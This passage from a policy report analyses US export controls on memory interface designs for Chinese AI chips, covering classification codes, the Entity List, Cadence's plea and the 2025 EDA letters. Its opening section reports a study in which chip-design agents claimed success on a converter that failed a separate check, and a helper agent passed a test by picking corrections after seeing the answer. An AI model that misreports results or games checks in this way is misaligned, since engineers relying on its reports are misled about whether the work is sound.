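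Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, tested how much of the whole job an agent can handle by having it design an analog-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number, in an open 130 nm process. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote programs that generated the circuit and its layout, ran the simulators, read the results and corrected its own work. Yoshioka ran three trials, each with different starting material.

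| | Earlier design supplied | Specification only | Specification and a set procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first layout | 0.9 hours | 8.9 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Total time | 18.9 hours | Missed the deadline | 26.8 hours |
| Chip area | 0.036 mm² | 0.100 mm² | 0.055 mm² |
| Met the specification | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extra help | None | Human advice and a stronger AI model | A stronger AI model |

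A human team would normally need weeks or months for this work. The agents also found real faults. In one trial, some capacitors had longer wires than others, which distorted the result. The agent found the cause by removing one kind of unwanted capacitance at a time, then predicted the improvement from a new arrangement to within 0.3 decibels of the simulated result.

A memory PHY is much harder to design than this converter. The converter takes about 5 million samples a second, while each HBM4 wire carries 8 billion bits a second. Yoshioka did not manufacture the converters, and the simulations left out noise and random differences between transistors, both of which matter a great deal in a PHY. The agents also reported success when they had failed. One result of 67 decibels, above the required 60, fell below 58 when a separate check included effects that the first simulation had handled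 wrongly. Another time, a helper agent passed the test by choosing correction values after seeing the answer, which would not work on a real chip.

Confidentiality is another obstacle, because designers usually may not send a commercial foundry's process data to an outside AI service. Yoshioka therefore also tested Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, two Chinese models that anyone can download, on university servers using a commercial 65 nm process. Kimi K3 completed five of six design tasks, and MiniMax M3 completed two. Neither could repair a faulty power regulator from a description of how it misbehaved on the board. Engineers face the same kind of problem the first time a new PHY fails to read from memory.

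Even a much better AI agent would not remove the wait for test chips. On the schedule above, two rounds of manufacturing and measurement take about 14 months, whoever designs the circuit. AI would mostly reduce the number of engineers a team needs, so it would help small companies more than Huawei, which already has the engineers.

The most important result for a control is how much the earlier design helped. Yoshioka gave the agent the structure of an older 65 nm converter, the relative sizes of its transistors, design notes and pictures of the layout, but no layout file and no confidential numbers from the foundry. With that package the agent finished sooner and produced the smallest chip. A company that once licensed a PHY for TSMC's process may already have similar material in its manuals and engineers' notes. If agents learn to do the same for fast interfaces, such a company could port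 its old PHY to a Chinese foundry with far fewer analog engineers, and refusing it a new licence would delay it much less.

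## What export rules already reach

The United States can already block many transfers of memory interface designs, but usually because of who would receive them, since few US rules restrict the designs themselves. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, publishes a list of restricted items and gives each an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). This number and the destination determine whether an exporter needs a licence. Other rules depend on the recipient or the intended use, and some apply to almost any American item.

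### Why a licensed design usually counts as technology

An ECCN starts with a digit for the field (3 means electronics) and a letter for the kind of item. The letter A stands for finished goods (which the regulations call commodities), D for software, and E for technology. An AI accelerator is a commodity under 3A090, and the information needed to develop one may be technology under 3E001.

The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Their examples include blueprints, engineering designs and computer-aided design files. Development covers every stage before serial production, including layout, so a PHY layout fits the definition closely. Suppliers can reasonably treat the controller's code as technology too, because it describes a circuit rather than a program that a computer can run, which is the legal meaning of software. A lawyer could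 still argue that the code is software, since a simulator can execute it.

One delivery can contain several kinds of item. The routine that trains the PHY is software, and a test board is a commodity. An engineer who explains to a foreign customer why its first chips cannot read from memory is also exporting technology, just as if she had sent a file. A licence requirement on a design would therefore usually cover the supplier's later help with it.

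### Arithmetic speed and memory density

The main control on AI chips is based on how much arithmetic they can do. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the central measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of each number in bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, which is enough to bring it under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the 3A090 entry. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its performance density (TPP divided by the area of its advanced logic dies in mm²) is at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips.

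Memory bandwidth doesn't appear in either paragraph. The first version, from October 2022, limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, but it expressly excluded connections to volatile memory, the category that includes DRAM.

BIS added memory itself in December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new ECCN entries and eight revised ones in that rule, for HBM, chipmaking equipment and the associated software and technology. The HBM control, 3A090.c, applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per mm² of package area. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that all HBM then in production exceeded this threshold. With typical package sizes, the three memories compare as follows:

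| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Package area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stack | 1,229 | about 121 | about 10 | Yes |
| GDDR7 chip | 128 | about 168 | about 0.8 | No |
| LPDDR5X package | 68 | about 174 | about 0.4 | No |

The fastest GDDR7 chip in the JEDEC standard, at 192 GB/s, reaches only about 1.1. A GDDR7 chip of the same size would need 336 GB/s to reach the threshold, so the entry is unlikely to cover GDDR7 by accident.

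### Whether a PHY is "required" for a controlled chip

3E001 controls technology for developing or producing the chips listed in the A entries, including 3A090. It applies only to "required" technology, which the regulations limit to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance level. It therefore does not cover a circuit design merely because the design goes into a controlled accelerator.

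The regulations explain the term "required" with an imaginary product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A factory using methods A, B and C can reach at most 399 MHz, but adding D and E lets it reach 400. Only D and E count as "required", even though the factory could not make the product without A, B and C.

A PHY is like technologies A, B and C in the EAR's example of "required" technology, because it is not responsible for the controlled performance. Suppose two accelerators have the same arithmetic units and a TPP of 4,800. One has eight HBM3E stacks and reads 9,832 GB/s, and the other has eight LPDDR5X interfaces and reads 546 GB/s. The first can generate an answer up to 18 times as fast, but both fall under 3A090.a because of their arithmetic units, and both would still do so with no working memory.

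A regulator could object that performance density depends on die area, so a smaller PHY could push a chip over the 5.92 threshold. For example, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 520 mm² has a density of 5.77, and a PHY that saved 20 mm² would raise it to 6.0. But any other block on the chip could save the same area, so it is hard to call the PHY peculiarly responsible. It would also be odd for the same PHY to need a licence for one chip and not for another.

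The HBM entry does not change this answer for a PHY on the processor, because its threshold applies to the memory stack and the processor's PHY is not part of the stack. The design of an HBM base die is different, because the base die contains the stack's own interface and helps determine its bandwidth. If memory makers move the controller and other circuits onto the base die, as custom HBM allows, 3E001 could well cover a design that it does not cover today.

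A complete accelerator layout contains the arithmetic units as well as the PHY. Because of the arithmetic units, it includes technology required for a 3A090 chip. A company that sends the finished layout to a Chinese partner would therefore need a licence under 3E001, but a supplier that sends only the PHY would not.

The answer would also change if BIS classified chips by memory bandwidth, which it has begun to use as a threshold in licensing, though not in classification. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell China its H20 accelerator, which it had designed to stay below the arithmetic thresholds. The requirement covered chips matching the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. In January 2026 BIS agreed to review licence applications for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. That limit allows five HBM3E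 stacks, at 6,145 GB/s, but not six. Neither measure makes bandwidth part of the definition of 3A090, so a PHY still falls outside 3E001.

### Codes that do cover circuit design

US law already restricts one kind of licensed circuit design by performance. Entry 3E002 on the US export control list covers technology for processor cores with certain features, such as producing more than four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle. The entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on common lists of sensitive goods, so Britain and other members have it too.

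This entry probably explains a decision by Arm, the British company whose processor designs are used in most phones and many servers. The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Arm would not sell its most powerful server designs, the Neoverse V series, to Chinese customers including Alibaba, because it had concluded that Britain and the United States would not grant export licences. The Neoverse V1 can produce eight 64-bit results per cycle, while Arm's N2, a less powerful server core, produces four. If 3E002 was the reason, its threshold fell between these two designs, and Chinese customers could still license the N2.

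The Arm case shows that governments can control design IP directly, and that a supplier may comply without a public refusal. It is less useful as evidence of what such a control achieves, because Alibaba could still buy or design other server processors and already had its own Arm-based chip. The entry also works because a core's performance is easy to state in a rule. No ECCN sets a comparable limit for a memory interface, for example in GB/s.

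Two other entries concern gate-all-around transistors, which foundries use at their newest nodes, starting with Samsung's 3 nm and TSMC's 2 nm. In 2022 BIS created 3D006, which controls EDA software specially designed for developing chips with these transistors. It covers tools that turn a circuit description into a layout and tools that optimise power or timing. 3D006 does not cover PHYs, since they are not EDA software, but a Chinese team would need the controlled tools to lay out its own PHY at 2 nm.

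In September 2024 BIS added 3E905, which controls technology for developing or producing chips with the same transistors. The American chip industry's trade association sent BIS comments and questions on the rule (SIA, 2024). The entry most clearly covers the recipes for making the transistors. A finished PHY layout for a 2 nm process also contains these transistors, and development includes layout, so a cautious supplier might apply for a licence. The "required" test again favours the supplier, because the foundry's process produces the transistor structure and the PHY only uses it. This is the only case where the manufacturing process might change a PHY's classification.

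### 3D991, 3E991 and the missing public classifications

Most interface designs probably fall under 3E991, a low-level code for technology used to develop the ordinary chips in 3A991, which include many processors below the 3A090 thresholds. The matching code for software is 3D991, which includes most EDA tools. If the intended chip has no entry, the design falls into EAR99, the label for items that are subject to US rules but not listed in any entry.

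An exporter usually needs no licence to send a 3E991 item to China, because the code mainly restricts exports to countries that the United States accuses of supporting terrorism. But 3E991 technology, unlike EAR99 technology, is on a list of items that need a licence for Chinese military users. The difference could matter for a supplier whose customer designs chips for the Chinese armed forces.

Public classifications of particular HBM, GDDR7 or LPDDR5X designs are scarce. Suppliers normally classify their own products and give customers the code with the contract or delivery. A supplier in doubt can ask BIS for a ruling, but the law generally keeps such filings confidential. The best public indication is the suppliers' disclosures about the May 2025 letters that briefly stopped sales to China, which described the affected software and technology as 3D991 and 3E991. This supports the reasoning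 above but does not settle the code for any one PHY, since BIS could classify a design built for 2 nm or for an HBM base die differently.

BIS could therefore bring interface designs under control simply by changing their classification code. It could also require licences for 3E991 items one company at a time.

### The Entity List and Cadence's guilty plea

The Entity List can require a licence for every item subject to US export rules, including items classified as EAR99. A PHY's classification therefore hardly matters when the buyer is Huawei, Moore Threads, Biren or Cambricon, which are all on the list. The licence requirement also covers an American supplier's help in fitting the design into a chip.

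Some listed companies have subsidiaries that are not on the list. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with a rule that extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary can license a design in its own name if it will not pass the design to its parent. A supplier that knows the subsidiary will pass it on still needs an export licence.

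The largest known case involving design IP shows how a buyer on the Entity List can keep buying under another name. The Commerce Department added China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) to the list in February 2015 because it had used American parts in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university, which bought under the name Central South CAD Center. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls. The sales of design tools and design IP were worth $45.3 million, and the penalties were more than $140 million after credits.

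According to the Justice Department, some employees knew who the customer was and told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese because the subject was too sensitive. Cadence also transferred tools or design technology to Phytium, a processor company closely tied to the university, without the required licence. The public accounts do not identify the circuits Cadence supplied, which may or may not have included memory interfaces.

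The penalties in the Cadence case were about three times the value of the sales, which gives suppliers a strong reason to check their customers. But the sales went on for years, and the guilty plea came a decade after the university was listed, so the university had ample time to build chips with whatever it received. If Cadence had needed a licence for every Chinese customer, it would have had to apply in the name of the CAD centre, and an official might have noticed from the address that the centre was linked to the university.

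### Chips made at a listed foundry

The United States added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. A PHY hard macro for a SMIC process must eventually reach SMIC, which needs the layout to make its masks. An American supplier needs a licence to send it there directly. If the supplier instead sends it to an unlisted Chinese chip designer, the designer needs a licence to pass it on to SMIC at tape-out. A supplier that knows the designer will pass it on also needs a licence for the first delivery.

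The supplier would also find it hard to create the hard macro at all, because it would need SMIC's process design kit and a test chip, and ordering the test chip means sending SMIC the layout. A separate end-use rule requires a licence for any item subject to US rules that will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory making logic at 16/14 nm or below, even if the factory is not on the Entity List.

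BIS reviews licence applications for SMIC's older processes case by case, but presumes it will refuse those for items uniquely needed at 10 nm or below. Reuters reported in 2021 that BIS had approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. The list therefore does not completely block supplies for SMIC's older nodes, but it comes close to banning an American PHY for its 7 nm process.

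The designer of an accelerator that SMIC makes at 7 nm must therefore already get its PHY from somewhere else. It can license one from Innosilicon or another Chinese company, build its own, or adapt an American design that it should not be using. A new control on American interface designs would add almost nothing to the restrictions on such a chip. It could still affect unlisted Chinese companies that use foreign foundries, of which there were many until late 2026.

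### Designs from outside the United States

US export rules cover foreign-made items in two main ways. First, they cover an item if American content makes up at least 25% of its value, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. Second, the foreign direct product rules can cover an item with no American content if it was made with certain American technology, software or equipment. For example, BIS can control a product that is made entirely abroad and never passes through the United States if its maker used US design software, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

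Chip designers outside the United States almost always use tools from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. The Commerce Department has indicated fairly clearly that a PHY layout made with those tools is itself their direct product. When it announced the first version of its rule against Huawei in May 2020, its examples of covered items included semiconductor designs that Huawei produced with US software.

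These rules apply only to listed companies marked with particular footnotes. Footnote 1 marks Huawei and its affiliates, and footnote 4 marks companies connected with supercomputing and AI, including Biren, Moore Threads and Cambricon. For both groups, the rules cover foreign-made items produced with software or technology in certain export-control categories, including 3D991 and 3E991. So if a South Korean company lays out an LPDDR5X PHY with Cadence's tools and sells it to Moore Threads, it probably needs a US licence, even if none of its engineers has worked in the United States.

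The same logic formally applies to Innosilicon. If it designs a PHY with American software and delivers it to Huawei, the transfer is subject to US rules even though both companies are in China. But BIS has little ability to discover such a transfer, or to punish it short of adding Innosilicon to the Entity List and cutting it off from American tools. Joinsilicon's lawyers concluded that no US restrictions applied, which could be right if none of its customers has an Entity List footnote.

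Qualcomm's purchase of Alphawave doesn't by itself make Alphawave's British designs subject to US export rules, because those rules mostly depend on the item rather than on who owns the company. Americans who work at Alphawave can still face limits on what they may support.

| Buyer of a PHY | American supplier | Foreign supplier using American tools | Chinese supplier using American tools |
|---|---|---|---|
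| Unlisted Chinese designer, chip made abroad | Usually no licence | Outside US rules | Outside US rules |
| Huawei, Biren, Moore Threads or Cambricon | Licence, usually refused | Licence probably needed | Licence probably needed, hard to enforce |
| Unlisted Chinese designer, chip made at SMIC | Licence, usually refused at 10 nm or below | Usually outside US rules | Usually outside US rules |

The largest gap is in the last row. Footnotes 1 and 4 do not generally apply to SMIC, so a Malaysian or Taiwanese supplier with little American content could in principle sell a PHY for SMIC's process to an unlisted company. The supplier might still refuse, because it depends on American tools and does not want to be listed.

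### The rule of November 2026

BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, mainly concerns data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also affects designers who use foreign foundries, because it tightens the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make on their customers.

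Those checks date from January 2025, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced a presumption. A foundry or packager must assume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes three ways to overcome it:

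1. BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as authorized.
2. The foundry packages the chip outside China and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company gives the same kind of attestation.

The 2025 rule set a higher transistor limit for chips without HBM, rising to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. An accelerator built around GDDR7 or LPDDR5X could therefore have more transistors than one with HBM and still pass. Only the transistor count and the presence of HBM had to be attested, so a foundry had no reason to ask about any other memory interface.

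The November rule removes the second and third routes for designers in China and other countries in US Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also removes them for designers whose ultimate parent company is based in one of these places. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a designer must now generally be approved or authorized. A new provision also requires a licence for a 3A090.a chip, whatever its destination, if the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

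BIS lists approved designers by name after reviewing them. Authorized status is a temporary alternative. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that it is open only to designers based in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which contain close US partners. Israeli designers are not eligible, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. An earlier BIS rule (2026), which took effect in April, extended the deadline for applying to become an approved designer to 31 December 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorized for 180 days, so the last of them would lose that status around the end of June 2027.

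This affects suppliers of interface designs as well as accelerator companies, because the suppliers order test chips, and a PHY that cannot be tested in silicon is much harder to sell. Joinsilicon has a Chinese parent, so a foreign foundry must now presume that Joinsilicon's 4 nm chips are controlled unless BIS approves the company. SkyeChip is in Malaysia and cannot be authorized either. Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions* reports that SkyeChip told the Malaysian stock exchange it expected no material effect on its results for the year to March 2027, but was still seeking legal advice and consulting its foundry partners.

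How far the presumption reaches in practice is uncertain. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) quotes the regulatory text and adds that the chip must also meet transistor-count criteria. If so, a small test chip might fall outside the presumption. The article also cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused several shipments to Chinese and other designers, and an unnamed source who expected the rule to affect phone and car chips. TSMC had not confirmed the pause.

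The rule's data-centre control will rarely apply to design files, although it covers "associated software and technology" as well as advanced chips and servers. It applies when an exporter knows that an item will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, the equivalent of about 760 H100s, whereas a design file goes to a chip designer or a foundry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the control also leaves out HBM sold as separate memory.

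The new licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries also covers related technology, so it could affect transfers of designs. Suppose a Taiwanese company develops a 3A090 accelerator with American technology and sends the full layout to Malaysian engineers, who will fit the PHY. The layout probably contains technology required for a controlled chip, so the company would need a licence. The Malaysian engineers could send their PHY design back without one. Both outcomes depend on the "required" test, which the November rule does not change.

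In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, that would give it power over remote access. A control on interface designs would not have this problem, since sending a design file abroad is plainly an export of technology.

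### Published information and open standards

These rules don't cover technology and software that are already public, meaning that anyone can obtain them and pass them on without restriction, for example through a website, a library, a conference or a subscription open to all. They also exclude the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists open-source technology alongside third-party computing and mature-node technology in its discussion of gaps in the chip controls.

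For memory interfaces, the excluded material includes the JEDEC standards for HBM, GDDR7 and LPDDR5X, the DFI specification, the Wavious PHY code, LiteDRAM and the published papers on university test chips. A listed company may read and use all of it, even if American suppliers refuse to supply the company. The JEDEC standards define how the memory behaves and which signals it expects, but leave the design of the processor's PHY to each company. A designer can therefore learn from them exactly what its circuit must do, but very little about how to build it.

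Helping to write a standard raises a separate issue because members exchange unpublished information. Huawei temporarily suspended its JEDEC membership after its listing in 2019. BIS later allowed companies to share some low-level technology with listed firms during standards work if the aim is a published standard. The exemption lets American companies keep taking part in writing new memory standards, and it gives Chinese engineers early knowledge of the next interface they will have to build.

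A supplier's own files remain subject to US rules even when thousands of customers have them, because licensees receive them in confidence. If a company publishes its design online for anyone to copy, as Wavious did, US rules no longer apply to the design. An authority that wanted to restrict interface designs would therefore also need a rule for companies that give them away.

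## What happened when the United States cut off design tools and IP in 2025

For about six weeks in mid-2025, the largest suppliers of chip design software needed a licence from BIS to sell software or design technology to anyone in China. Two of them, Synopsys and Cadence, also license memory interfaces, so the restriction is the closest precedent for controlling interface designs. It took effect within days and ended as part of a trade deal.

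### The letters

BIS acted through is-informed letters, which each impose a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. Cadence received its letter on 23 May 2025. Siemens, the German company that owns the third large EDA business, received notice the same day, according to its software chief (Hemmelgarn, 2025, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*). Synopsys received its letter on 29 May.

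Cadence said in a securities filing that it needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer EDA software and technology classified under 3D991 and 3E991 if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user located anywhere (summarised in Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports*, 2025). Exporters had previously sent items under these two low-level export control codes to most Chinese customers without a licence.

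BIS had normally used such letters against named companies or for specific items, such as Nvidia's H20 in April. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* explains that treating all of China as posing an unacceptable risk of military use was new. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a Taiwanese or South Korean PHY supplier that had not received one could in principle have kept selling.

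The suppliers lost access to the market on different days. Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025) recounts that Synopsys told investors on 28 May that it had received no letter, then withdrew its financial forecasts when one arrived the next day. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) quotes a source at a Chinese chip design company who, on 29 May, could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens' Calibre but could still access Synopsys' software.

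### What customers lost and what they kept

Within a day, Synopsys sent staff in China an internal letter telling them to stop sales, deliveries and new orders, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025), which is based on a Reuters report. Synopsys also closed its customer support site to Chinese customers. The halt applied to everyone in China, including engineers at the Chinese offices of foreign companies.

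Software already installed kept working, but Kirkland & Ellis concluded that the letters barred updates, patches and other services. Synopsys' EDA contracts usually run for two to three and a half years, with a new licence key each year, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). Chinese customers could therefore expect to use the tools at least until their contracts ended. They could also keep using design IP they had already downloaded, but could not download more.

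The effect on a chip designer depended on how far its project had progressed. A team that already had its PHY files and design tools could continue, but without corrected files or help from the supplier's engineers. A team about to choose a PHY could not get one from Synopsys or Cadence, and might also have been unable to buy the software to design the rest of the chip.

### Whether the letters covered memory interfaces

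The letters probably covered licensed interface designs, but neither Synopsys nor Cadence seems to have said so publicly. The strongest evidence is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, which concerns Cadence's earlier export violations. In it, the Bureau classified the design IP in seven sales or attempted sales to a listed Chinese university, worth about $10.8 million in total, as 3E991 technology, one of the two codes in the letters. That IP may not have included a memory PHY.

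The letters' wording leaves some doubt about whether they covered design IP, because "EDA software and technology" could mean only technology related to design tools. Synopsys first read the restrictions broadly, telling staff that they prohibited sales of its products and services in China generally. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters on 12 June, citing one unnamed source, that Synopsys had restarted sales of design IP and some hardware to certain existing customers the week before. It had also reopened its support site with restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China* cites a Digitimes report that several Chinese chip companies could log in again after a call between Presidents Trump and Xi on 5 June.

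Synopsys may have decided that the letter did not cover all its IP, or BIS may have given it permission. Some existing customers seem to have gone without new IP for less than two weeks, while the restriction on essential design tools continued. Renewed access to IP could not help new customers, who still needed design software to put it into a chip. The lack of tools was the more serious obstacle for them, and we can learn little from most of the episode about the effect of refusing interface designs alone.

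### How a trade deal ended the restriction

BIS withdrew the requirements on 2 July, 40 days after its letter to Cadence and 34 days after its letter to Synopsys. By the next day, Siemens had restored full access to software and technology under both codes, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Synopsys and Cadence were still restoring access.

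The withdrawal was part of a deal over rare earths, metals used in products such as electric motors. Hawkins reports in *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal* that the White House had restricted design software in May partly in response to Chinese limits on rare-earth exports. Under the deal, China agreed to approve exports of critical minerals faster, and the United States agreed to allow sales of design software, ethane and jet engines.

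American officials disagreed about whether this was a good trade. Some considered the design software controls less important than the limits on Nvidia's chips, which stayed in place. Others thought the software controls were too important to give up. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, told Hawkins that design software was one of the few inputs to Huawei's chip development still unrestricted, and that restricting it would have badly delayed the company's next chips.

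Fedasiuk's claim needs qualification. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, so American suppliers already needed a licence to sell it design software. A restriction on all of China could still have made it harder for Huawei to obtain software through unlisted companies. BIS found that gaps in Cadence's systems let Huawei and SMIC download its software even after they were listed, although they did not receive the keys to run most of it. A PHY layout usually has no such key, so a similar mistake with design IP could be harder to contain.

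China also had leverage over one of the suppliers, Synopsys, which needed approval from the Chinese competition authority to buy the engineering software company Ansys for $35 billion. TrendForce cites a Financial Times report that the authority delayed its decision while the software restrictions were in force. Synopsys completed the purchase on 17 July, about two weeks after BIS withdrew the letters. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but a supplier with a large business in China can be vulnerable to retaliation when the United States restricts its products.

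The reversal was quick partly because BIS had imposed the requirements by letter and could cancel them the same way. Other controls remained in place, so the withdrawal did not reopen ordinary sales to companies on the Entity List.

### The effect on Synopsys' sales

The letter to Synopsys was in force for 34 of the 92 days in the company's May to July 2025 financial quarter. In its quarterly filing, reproduced by Equibles, the company reported Design IP revenue of $427.6 million, down 8% from $463.1 million a year earlier. The segment's adjusted operating profit fell by almost half, from $169.7 million to $86.0 million.

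A halt in deliveries quickly reduces Synopsys's IP revenue because the company records most of an IP licence fee as revenue when it delivers the design. It spreads revenue from design software over contracts of about three years, so existing software contracts continued to produce revenue during the restriction.

Synopsys gave three reasons for the weakness in IP. Export restrictions, including the letter, had disrupted the start of new chip projects in China. A major foundry customer had bought less than expected. Some of the company's own decisions about which designs to develop had not produced the results it wanted. Synopsys did not name the foundry or say how much of the loss each cause accounted for.

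On the September earnings call, Synopsys chief executive Sassine Ghazi said that China and the foundry customer were the main causes of the quarter's shortfall, according to Intrinsic Alpha's *Earnings Call Transcript*. A Morgan Stanley analyst on the call estimated that IP revenue was about $120 million below expectations, more than three times its fall from the previous year. The gap was larger than the fall because Synopsys had planned for growth. Neither figure isolates the effect of the letters.

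The filing also makes it possible to compare the quarter with the six months before it.

| Synopsys revenue, change from a year earlier | November 2024 to April 2025 | May to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design IP | −1% | −8% |
| Design software, hardware and other tools | +5% | +23% |
| All products in China | −28% | −7% |

Most of the drop in IP revenue came in the quarter when BIS sent the letters, which is consistent with the restriction having had an effect. The figures for China are harder to explain, because Synopsys' sales there had already been falling sharply and fell more slowly during the restriction. Part of the earlier fall arose because the first quarter of the previous financial year had an extra week. The company does not break down its Chinese sales by product, so IP sales in China could have fallen while hardware sales rose. Some customers may also have bought more after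 BIS withdrew the letters, in case the restrictions came back.

Synopsys's total revenue for the quarter was $1,740 million. The day before it received the letter, the company had forecast at least $1,755 million (Synopsys, 2025). Revenue was less than 1% below the low end of that forecast, even though the restriction covered China, which had provided about 16% of the company's sales in its 2024 financial year.

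Ghazi said the effect on customers lasted longer than the restriction. Chinese companies questioned whether to make multi-year commitments to Synopsys, and how broad those commitments should be. They also worried about whether they could finish a chip they had started, or as he put it, "Can they tape it out?" This concern is especially relevant to a PHY, because replacing one late in a project means redoing part of the chip's layout and package. A customer may therefore avoid a supplier that could be cut off, even if that supplier can sell to it today.

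Reuters (2025) reported that Synopsys' shares fell nearly 35% in one day after the results, though the foundry customer and the cost of buying Ansys probably contributed. The company expected IP sales to stay weak into the next financial year. In August 2026 Synopsys announced that Design IP revenue had grown from a year earlier in the quarter to July. Revenue needed to grow more than 8% to return to its level of two years before.

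### How Chinese companies responded

Shares of Chinese design software makers rose on news of the cutoff, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*. Empyrean, one of the largest, announced that it aimed to join the top tier of suppliers. Stewart Randall of the consultancy Intralink wrote for TechNode (2025) that China had at least 60 such companies, more than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that the combined share of design software sales in China held by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens had fallen from over 90% in 2019 to around 80%.

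The Chinese toolmakers could replace less than their number suggests. Randall found that the Chinese tools that had passed customer trials mostly served analog circuits and older process nodes. Empyrean and Primarius, another Chinese supplier, advertised support for 7 nm or even 5 nm but covered only part of the design process. These gaps would be a problem for a team designing its own PHY, because it needs good analog tools for the same advanced node as the accelerator. Randall thought that losing all foreign tools would be a catastrophe for Chinese chip designers, but that heavier use would help domestic tools improve. His firm helps Western technology companies expand in East Asia, so it has an interest in continued trade, but his argument that tools need real customers to improve is plausible.

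Chinese suppliers of interface designs had a similar opportunity, but the available evidence doesn't show how many customers they gained from the restriction. Innosilicon delivered its LPDDR6 design seven months after the letters, but had almost certainly started work on it before May 2025. The server company that bought most of Joinsilicon's licences in 2025 may also have planned its purchase before the letters, or had other reasons to choose a domestic supplier.

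The restriction was also too short to test whether Chinese companies could replace American PHYs. It lasted forty days, and a new team would probably need two to three years to develop a PHY. A designer that lost access in May could hardly have hired the engineers before access returned in July. But it could prepare for another cut-off by licensing a Chinese PHY for its next chip instead of developing one. Hawkins reports that EDA companies were already worried that their Chinese customers would look for other suppliers.

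## How a control on interface designs could be written and combined with EDA controls

A supplier has to know whether a control applies before it sends a design to a customer. A rule could define the controlled designs by the type of memory, by the total bandwidth of the finished chip, by the customer or by the process node. Three products illustrate how well each definition separates AI accelerators from consumer chips:

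- A phone processor with one LPDDR5X interface has 64 data pins and a bandwidth of 68 GB/s.
- Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 512 data pins of GDDR7 at 28 Gb/s, which gives 512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 GB/s.
- An accelerator with eight LPDDR5X interfaces has a bandwidth of 546 GB/s. Qualcomm's AI200, which the company planned to start selling in 2026 with 768 GB of LPDDR memory per card, is a real accelerator built on this kind of memory. Qualcomm's announcement did not give the card's bandwidth, so the examples assume eight interfaces.

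### Memory type and total bandwidth

Memory type is the easiest definition to apply, because a supplier always knows which memory its PHY serves. A rule that covered only HBM would exclude the phone and the gaming card, but it would also miss the AI200. Adding LPDDR5X would cover the AI200, but also new phone, laptop and car chips. Qualcomm, one of the largest designers of phone processors, could need two licences for the same PHY, one for a phone and one for an accelerator. Adding GDDR7 would be less disruptive, since few companies design graphics processors.

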